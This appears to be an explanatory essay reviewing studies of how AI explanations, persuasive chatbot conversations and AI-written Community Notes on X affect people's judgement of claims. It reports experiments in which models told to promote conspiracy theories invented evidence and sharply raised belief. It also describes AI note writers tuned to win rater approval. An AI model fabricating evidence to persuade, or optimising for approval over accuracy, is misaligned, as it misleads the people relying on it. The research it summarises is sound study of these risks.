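Explanations reduced how much people read. In the group without them, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Certainty scores also swayed people, who used 63% of the verdicts the AI was more certain about and 47% of the others, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether a verdict was right.

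When the researchers tested an earlier version of the task, with no time limit and a choice between "true" and "false", people tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI. The AI's verdict may add little for people who have the relevant documents and enough time.

### Warnings and check buttons

Developers could also prompt people to check an AI's answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new health assistant, which always gave false information. Half of the participants talked to a more conversational version. The researchers also varied how people could verify the answer: some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the evidence, some could choose to click it, and the rest had none of these.

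In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who used a verification button, which nearly half did when they had the choice. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start.

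Everything the assistant told people was false, so a button that made them doubt all health advice, including good advice, would have scored just as well.

### When readers cannot check the answer

In all of these experiments, some participants could use their own knowledge or look at evidence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to prevent both in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. Such people know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

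Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every judgement they got right. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning, known as a reasoning trace
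- the answer with a summary of that reasoning, which is what the leading AI companies usually show
- the answer with an argument that it was correct, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards

The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

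| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The paper's figures differ slightly between its tables, so accuracy is not always the exact average of the correct judgements on right and wrong answers.)

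These results do not support the abstract's claim that giving arguments for and against is the only condition that improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace were just as accurate as people who saw both sides, at 60.4%. They accepted right answers 21.0 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20.8 points for people who saw both sides and 6.2 points for people who saw only the answer. The signal-detection measure *d′* follows a similar pattern, at about 0.57 for the trace, 0.54 for both sides and 0.16 for the answer alone.

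The conditions differed in the kind of mistake people made. Those who saw the trace accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, while those who saw arguments for and against were more cautious. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. So did those who saw the reasoning summary, although the paper says this happened only with arguments for and against.

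Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. In their table, however, false trust was highest for the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people who saw only the answer had too little information to tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided arguments did make people accept more wrong answers, 58.0% instead of 54.2%, but they increased acceptance of right answers much more.

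The sample is also too small to rank the conditions. Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about as large as its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Even the rise in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4% is about 1.3 standard errors, and the uncertainty is probably greater than this suggests because each person made several judgements. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

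### The effect of a better AI

The tie between traces and two-sided arguments depends on half of the answers being wrong. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but the AI was right 90% of the time. People who saw the trace would then score about 72%. People who saw both sides would score about 66%, because they accepted fewer answers and most of the answers would now be right. Both groups would do far worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would score 90%.

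False trust would fall to about 7% in both conditions, even though nobody had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore a useful measure of how often the answers people accept are wrong, but a poor one for comparing experiments whose AI systems differ in accuracy. People who accept very few answers can also score well on it. Someone who accepts one right answer and rejects the other seven has no false trust.

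These figures show why an explanation that helps people with an unreliable AI could hinder them with a reliable one. They are not a forecast, since people would probably accept more answers from a system they knew to be better.

### Feeling helped

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written after the AI had answered, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, the only text in the study that the AI had produced while working towards its answer.

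When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so being confused by a trace was a reasonable cue to reject its answer. A tidy argument written afterwards may remove that cue.

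Results also varied with how well people knew the problem. Those who thought they could solve it with more time were most accurate with arguments for and against (64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone). Those who had no idea how to solve it did slightly better with the trace (58.9%) than with arguments for and against (56.7%). These subgroups are smaller still, but their results don't suggest that arguments for and against are the best help for the people who know least.

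### What readers can do

A reader who can open the source should usually do so before reading the AI's explanation of it. For a narrow claim, such as where a study took place, the relevant passage is probably enough. For a summary of findings, the passage may leave out something important, so the whole document is worth opening. The reader should also check who published the source. When Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability instead.

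A genuine passage can still give a one-sided picture if the AI chose it to support its verdict. Searching separately for evidence against the verdict offers some protection but takes time. On questions that divide specialists, the reader may find a respectable study on each side, and none of these experiments tested what happens then.

A reader who has no source to check can ask the AI for the strongest case against its verdict as well as the case for it. Experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues suggest that this makes people less likely to accept errors, but may also make them reject more right answers. If the reasoning doesn't make sense to her, she has reason to doubt the verdict. But an explanation that seems clear is only weak evidence that the verdict is right, as is a high certainty score if nobody has checked the AI's calibration.

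The wording of her request can also matter, and a question is safer than a statement for the AI to confirm. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims about which GPT-4o had invented facts and reversed each claim, so that it now said an event had not happened when the original said it had. GPT-4o still invented facts in 93% of its answers, and 57% of its explanations changed to agree with the reversed claim. When the claims were rewritten as questions, the share of answers with invented facts fell to 14%.

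Finally, she can leave the claim undecided. Palod and colleagues made participants call every answer correct or incorrect, but people outside an experiment can often wait. If a mistake would have serious consequences and she can't check the claim herself, she should find someone who can.

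## Experiments with persuasive conversation

In most experiments so far, people read a fixed explanation. Someone talking to a chatbot can raise objections and get answers, which may make the chatbot more convincing. Greater persuasiveness helps people judge claims only if the AI is more persuasive when it is right than when it is wrong, or if people become better at judging claims on their own.

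### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). About 60% then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their evidence and instructed to change their minds. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The other participants chatted with the model about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

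In two experiments, belief fell more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who had not. The difference was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others, and the effect had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again ten days and two months later.

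A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading, so accurate evidence seems to have changed participants' minds. The AI did not reduce belief in the few theories that were true, such as the one about the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. But only about 1% of participants named such a theory, and the margin of error was about 46 points either way, so this result is weak evidence that true beliefs resist persuasion.

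The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, a news release from the journal's publisher, the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and problems with the public data made some figures hard to reproduce. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, as Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The exact figures are best treated as provisional.

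Two follow-up experiments suggest that the evidence matters more than who presents it. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade them without counterevidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. But an AI can invent evidence, and the 2024 paper left open whether it would be as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them.

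### Talking people into them

Two years later, members of the same team tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory, much as in consultancy. In three of the experiments, they also allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the case against a theory was nearly always the accurate one.

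| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
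| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

Each of the first three rows describes a separate experiment. The fourth experiment used the other models and GPT-5.2, which is discussed separately below because it behaved so differently.

Unless the researchers told the AI to be accurate, it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against the theories than for them. GPT-4o moved people about equally far in both directions, with or without its safeguards. Claude and Grok moved people further towards the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the opposite. Making more false claims did not reliably make a model more persuasive either. More than 80% of the claims Gemini and Grok made for the theories were false, about twice Claude's share, yet Claude raised belief the most.

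One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99.

People also tended to like the AI better when it misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average and its arguments against them at 3.84. They said they learned more from the arguments for the theories, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued against one was challenging their judgement. People rated the AI about equally unbiased in both cases.

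In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, although the averages do not show this. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people when the AI argued against the theory, but in only 7% when it argued for it. Some of that gap may come from the scale. Belief started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise, and someone who started at 65 could not have risen by 40 points.

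### What limited the false arguments

After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. A second AI then went through the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and the participant whose belief had reached 99 ended at 10.

In the fourth experiment, people whose AI had argued against the theory also had a second conversation of this kind, and their belief stayed low. The corrections therefore did more than reverse whatever people had heard last. But they came immediately, from an AI that had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get such help.

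Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. This reduced the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the model's arguments against the theories remained about as persuasive as before.

There were two reasons for the smaller rise. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o had instructions to argue for the theory, it did not do so, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85.2%, belief rose by about 64% as much as it had with standard GPT-4o, or roughly 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

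(0.852 × 7.6) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.3

which is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. But even if it had always done so, the rise would have dropped from 11.9 points to about 7.6, so weaker arguments account for roughly half of the improvement.

The remaining 7.6 points show how far an AI can mislead people with selected facts. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

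OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly avoided promoting the theories, although the researchers had not told it to be accurate. When they told it to argue for a theory, it did so in 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. The other three models in that experiment argued for the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but users cannot assume that a given model will.

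The conversations also changed what people said they would post in public. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who said they would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini's arguments made no clear difference. Nobody actually posted anything, so these results show only what people said they would do.

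### Why conversation persuades

Two large British studies suggest that AI changes people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position using one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective approach, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

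Conversation also mattered. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when people could talk to it than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

An automated fact-check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other approaches. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A person talking to the most persuasive system would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

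False claims do not necessarily persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims. A model may make more mistakes because it has to produce more facts.

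Quantity also seems to explain why AI can out-argue experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

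The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, which was roughly how the debaters wrote. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because the limit changed both the length and the speed of its messages, the experiment cannot prove that the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

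Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

A chatbot that can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes may therefore pass Goldman's test of answering every objection, whether or not it is right. But both British studies concerned political positions, which have no ground truth. They can show whether the supporting claims were accurate, but not whether the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the right side.

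### What people keep afterwards

The effects on political opinions faded more than those on conspiracy beliefs. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People may keep a changed belief about a past event more easily than a changed opinion about policy, which they will hear others dispute again.

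A conversation can change someone's beliefs lastingly without teaching them a lasting skill. In the 2024 experiment, people who had discussed one conspiracy theory also became slightly less likely to believe others, which could be a sign of better judgement. But in the first of the 2026 experiments, people whose AI had argued for a theory became more likely to believe other theories. The conversations may therefore have changed people's general readiness to believe conspiracy theories without making them more discerning.

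Few studies have tested how well people judge claims on their own after they have used an AI. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to decide whether news headlines with images were real or fake. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% when people discussed the items with an AI, then returned to 60% when they judged new items alone.

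The same group then followed 67 people for four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which the group describes as the first month-long study of its kind. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
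| Accuracy after discussing an item, compared with before | 21.3 percentage points higher |
| Accuracy alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | 6.8 points lower (could be chance) |
| Accuracy alone on new items after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | 15.3 points lower |

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation, but their design cannot establish this because everyone in the study used the AI. People who never used it might also have done worse by the third session, out of boredom or because the later items were harder. The clearest decline came at the end of the sessions, after as many as nine rounds of conversation about each item, and the researchers mention fatigue as a possible cause. The study does show that three sessions of apparently successful help produced no measurable improvement in unaided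 judgement.

A chatbot designed to teach might do better than this one, which had instructions to persuade. In an exploratory analysis, people were better at spotting fake items on their own at the start of a session if their conversations included guiding questions, and worse if the AI gave the answer at the beginning. But the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so some correlations would probably have appeared by chance.

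The study also does not show whether people can learn when to distrust an AI. Before it began, the researchers removed the six items, out of 55, that their system had misjudged, so participants who accepted what the system told them would have been right almost every time.

### How much being convinced is worth

Suppose a chatbot is as likely to argue for the wrong side of a question as for the right one. If it persuades people equally well in both cases, half of the people it convinces will be wrong. In the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, a large change of mind was slightly more informative than that. The AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory and 7% when it argued for one. If all of the theories were false, the share of these large changes that went in the right direction was

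16 / (16 + 7) ≈ 70%

Nearly a third of the people who changed their minds this much would still have been wrong. Small changes were more common when the AI argued for a theory, so a reader who feels only a little more convinced has even less reason to think the AI is right.

Most chatbots that people consult are right more than half of the time. Suppose one is right about 80% of claims and is equally persuasive when it is wrong. Then 80% of the people it convinces will be right, the same share as if they had accepted its verdicts without reading the arguments. If they already know how accurate the chatbot is, being convinced by it gives them no further reason to think it is right.

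These experiments are an imperfect guide to everyday use because the researchers told the models which side to argue. A chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may express more doubt or present some of the evidence against its verdict. But it can also defend the mistake with many specific claims, and people in the British experiments hardly noticed which claims were inaccurate.

Persuasion by evidence can still do a lot of good when the system is truthful. People in the 2024 experiment gave up false beliefs, some firmly held, after reading claims that were almost all accurate. When the 2026 team instructed GPT-4o to be accurate, its case for conspiracy theories became much weaker, but its case against them barely changed. Requiring a model to be truthful therefore seems to reduce its ability to correct errors only a little.

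A reader cannot tell from the conversation whether a developer has done this, so she needs other evidence. Nearly all the theories in the 2026 experiments were false, so it is also unclear whether an instruction to be accurate would favour the better-supported side of a question specialists still disagree about.

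## AI fact-checking in use on X

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the claims or told the AI which side to argue. On X, formerly Twitter, people come across AI verdicts in everyday use. Anyone who doubts a post can tag Grok, X's chatbot, and publicly ask whether the post is true. AI programs also write many of X's Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post if enough volunteers approve them. X publishes the notes and their ratings, so outside researchers can study this system more closely than any other AI fact-checking in public use.

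### How X decides which notes to display

Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's. If X simply averaged the ratings, the political side with more raters could push its own notes through. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that win approval from people who usually disagree. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe how it works:

1. Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".
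2. The algorithm gives every rater a viewpoint factor, using only their record of ratings. People who tend to agree get similar factors. In practice, left-leaning raters have negative factors and right-leaning raters have positive ones.
3. For each note, the algorithm works out how much of the approval comes from raters' viewpoints. The approval that viewpoints cannot explain becomes the note's helpfulness score.
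4. X displays the note if its score is above a set threshold.

In simplified form, the algorithm looks for the numbers that best fit this equation:

rating = baseline + helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The baseline is how people rate notes in general, and the slant measures how strongly approval of this note depends on viewpoint.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, each with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, each with a viewpoint of +1, rate two notes. The baseline is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.25. (All of these numbers are invented.)

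| | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average of all 100 ratings | Slant | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 |

Note A has the higher average rating, but only because the left has more raters. The algorithm attributes most of note A's support to slant, so X displays only note B.

The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. If the pull has the same weight as five ratings, and the slant stays at zero, a note with *n* ratings keeps *n*/(*n* + 5) of its score. Note B would score 0.27 with 50 ratings, which is enough for display, but only 0.15 with five, even if raters liked it just as much.

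Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective minimum for display at ten ratings. A separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most are positive, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

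### How many notes AI writes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. These programs collect posts that users have questioned, research them and propose notes. Volunteers rate the notes under the same rules as notes written by people, and can see that an AI wrote them.

AI wrote 11% of the Community Notes displayed on X in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

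The most recent detailed figures cover June 2026 and come from the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, the company that runs the programme. The team's own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those displayed. Miller and colleagues' figures also imply that 59% of posts with a displayed note had at least one by an AI.

The team argues that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing them, and no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one in June. But people may have skipped those posts because an AI had already proposed a note. A working paper by Zhou and Hou, which Indicator describes, found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. AI was not yet writing notes then, so the finding suggests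 that volunteers may do less when an AI is already answering.

### How raters compare AI notes with human notes

Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write notes. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

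Raters in the political centre scored AI notes 0.104 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 points out of 100. For a rater with viewpoint *v*, the estimated advantage of AI notes was

0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

This gives about 10 points at *v* = −0.5, on the left, and about 1 point at *v* = 0.5, equally far to the right. The advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and about 1.0 on the left.

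Raters who evaluated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave the two the same rating 71% of the time. When they preferred one, it was the AI note about 54% of the time.

Although the AI notes were rated better, X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had notes of both kinds, the human note usually came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

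To test whether timing explained the lower display rate of AI notes, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher on average than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18). A slightly larger share of AI notes would also have qualified for display, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Timing is a plausible explanation, though the test does not show that AI notes would have been displayed more often if they had arrived first.

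The R Street Institute found the opposite pattern across all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But people can write notes on any post, while AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned. Also, 17.6% of the human notes said that a post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.8% (8.9 / 0.824). Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because it covers AI and human notes on the same posts.

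The paper describes only one AI writer, which its creators had spent a month refining. They had an interest in its success, but X's volunteers rated the notes, and other researchers can inspect the code. The volunteers knew which notes came from an AI, so their ratings may partly reflect what they think of AI.

They praised AI notes more often for good sources and neutral language, but also criticised them more often as unnecessary, typically because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. AI notes had the largest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

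### What people ask Grok

Community Notes take time to write and rate, while Grok replies almost at once. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Users asked it to verify something in 17.8% of them. More than three quarters of the users consulted it only once, and usually few people besides the person asking saw the reply.

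Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked only at requests for verification. They took a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok "is this true?" or something similar, and compared them with the Community Notes data. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts that users asked about, 84.4% had no note of any kind and only 3.3% had a displayed note. When a note did appear, it was typically more than seven hours after the first question to Grok.

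Those figures make Community Notes look worse than it is, because many of the posts may not have needed correcting. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a verdict of true or false. Among those it judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note, which is still a small share but twice the overall figure. The sample also leaves out posts that had disappeared by August 2026. Earlier research cited by Miller and colleagues found that users are more likely to delete a misleading post once it has a note, so the sample probably misses some of the programme's successes.

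Community Notes can't show readers that a post has been confirmed as true, but Grok can. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and raters marked these as helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading. X's rules kept all the confirming notes hidden. This is a weakness because human fact-checks helped people mainly by confirming true news in the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

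Comments on X, like Grok, can be a quick source of corrections. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, studied 1,841 misleading posts that later received notes. The first comment to dispute the post with a reason or evidence typically came within about six minutes, while the first note took 9.7 hours. The researchers did not check whether the comments were right.

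### How accurate Grok is on X

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.7 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI system that answered questions on X. They also had professional fact-checkers evaluate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

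A newer version of the study, which Wack and Warren summarise, used 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). This suggests that Grok was about as consistent with professional opinion as another fact-checker would have been. Its disagreements were not necessarily errors, because even a system that was always right would have disagreed with some of the fact-checkers when they disagreed with each other. The agreement rates are weak evidence of Grok's accuracy on the posts that divided the fact-checkers.

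The average may also hide poor performance during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the start of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. Grok has changed since then, but the problem remains. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of replies that mentioned Factnameh, a fact-checking organisation. Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material from the 2026 Middle East conflict and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers.

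Users can't easily tell which kind of reply they have received. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

Checking Grok's verdicts with a second AI helps somewhat. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of the posts. When Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts. But both systems search much of the same web, so they can repeat the same error.

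### How partisans respond

People's politics affect which AI they ask and how they react to it. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Some people therefore seem to judge a verdict partly by the product's reputation, which is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

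### When raters reject a true correction

Community Notes doesn't rely on one AI's reputation, because volunteers from different sides have to approve each note. Their approval shows that both sides find a note acceptable, but a true note can be unacceptable to one side.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated feed had published other candidates' votes a minute before his. Once the feed caught up, it showed that he had received 21,870 votes in the new batch, more than either of his main rivals. People and AI writers proposed over 50 Community Notes explaining this (Agents of Influence, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, 2026). X displayed none of them. The notes received plenty of ratings, but the raters could not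 agree, even though anyone could look up the vote counts.

The system may work worst on election claims. In October 2026, NewsGuard examined 189 posts that spread false claims about the American midterm elections and found that 176 had no note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Bridging gives each side nearly a veto, so a false claim that matters a lot to one side can go without a note however clear the evidence against it is.

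### The case for trusting displayed notes

A system that misses most falsehoods can still be right about the ones it corrects. The best evidence is a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, which examined notes about Covid-19 and vaccines. According to Miller and colleagues, the study found that 97% of the notes were entirely accurate.

A made-up example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose 80% of proposed notes are accurate, and that 12% of the accurate notes and 1.5% of the inaccurate ones win enough approval for display. X would then display

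(0.80 × 0.12) + (0.20 × 0.015) = 0.099

or about 10% of all notes. Of those, 0.096 / 0.099, or about 97%, would be accurate. But about 78% of the notes that X did not display would also be accurate. A reader who sees a note would have good reason to believe it, while one who sees no note would have learned very little.

Approval from both sides is also worth taking seriously because raters on each side, unlike the guru's followers in Goldman's example, have a motive to reject notes that unfairly favour the other. A false note with a political slant should therefore be less likely to win approval from both. This protection is weaker against errors that both sides share or that neither can detect. On a technical question, for example, raters may approve a note because it is calm, clear and full of links.

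Specialists largely agree about vaccine safety and good sources are easy to find, so 97% is probably too high for harder subjects. The study also appeared more than a year before X let AI write notes, so its result applies only to notes written by people. AI notes might be more or less accurate.

### AI writers that aim for approval

AI writers may weaken the link between approval and accuracy, because their developers can tune them to win approval. SpaceXAI's writer, for example, uses a model trained on notes that people had previously found helpful. The system drafts several notes, picks the one that a model predicts raters will like best, and discards it if other models predict it will fail. After publication, the system tracks the note's ratings and can delete it if it is unpopular after as few as three ratings.

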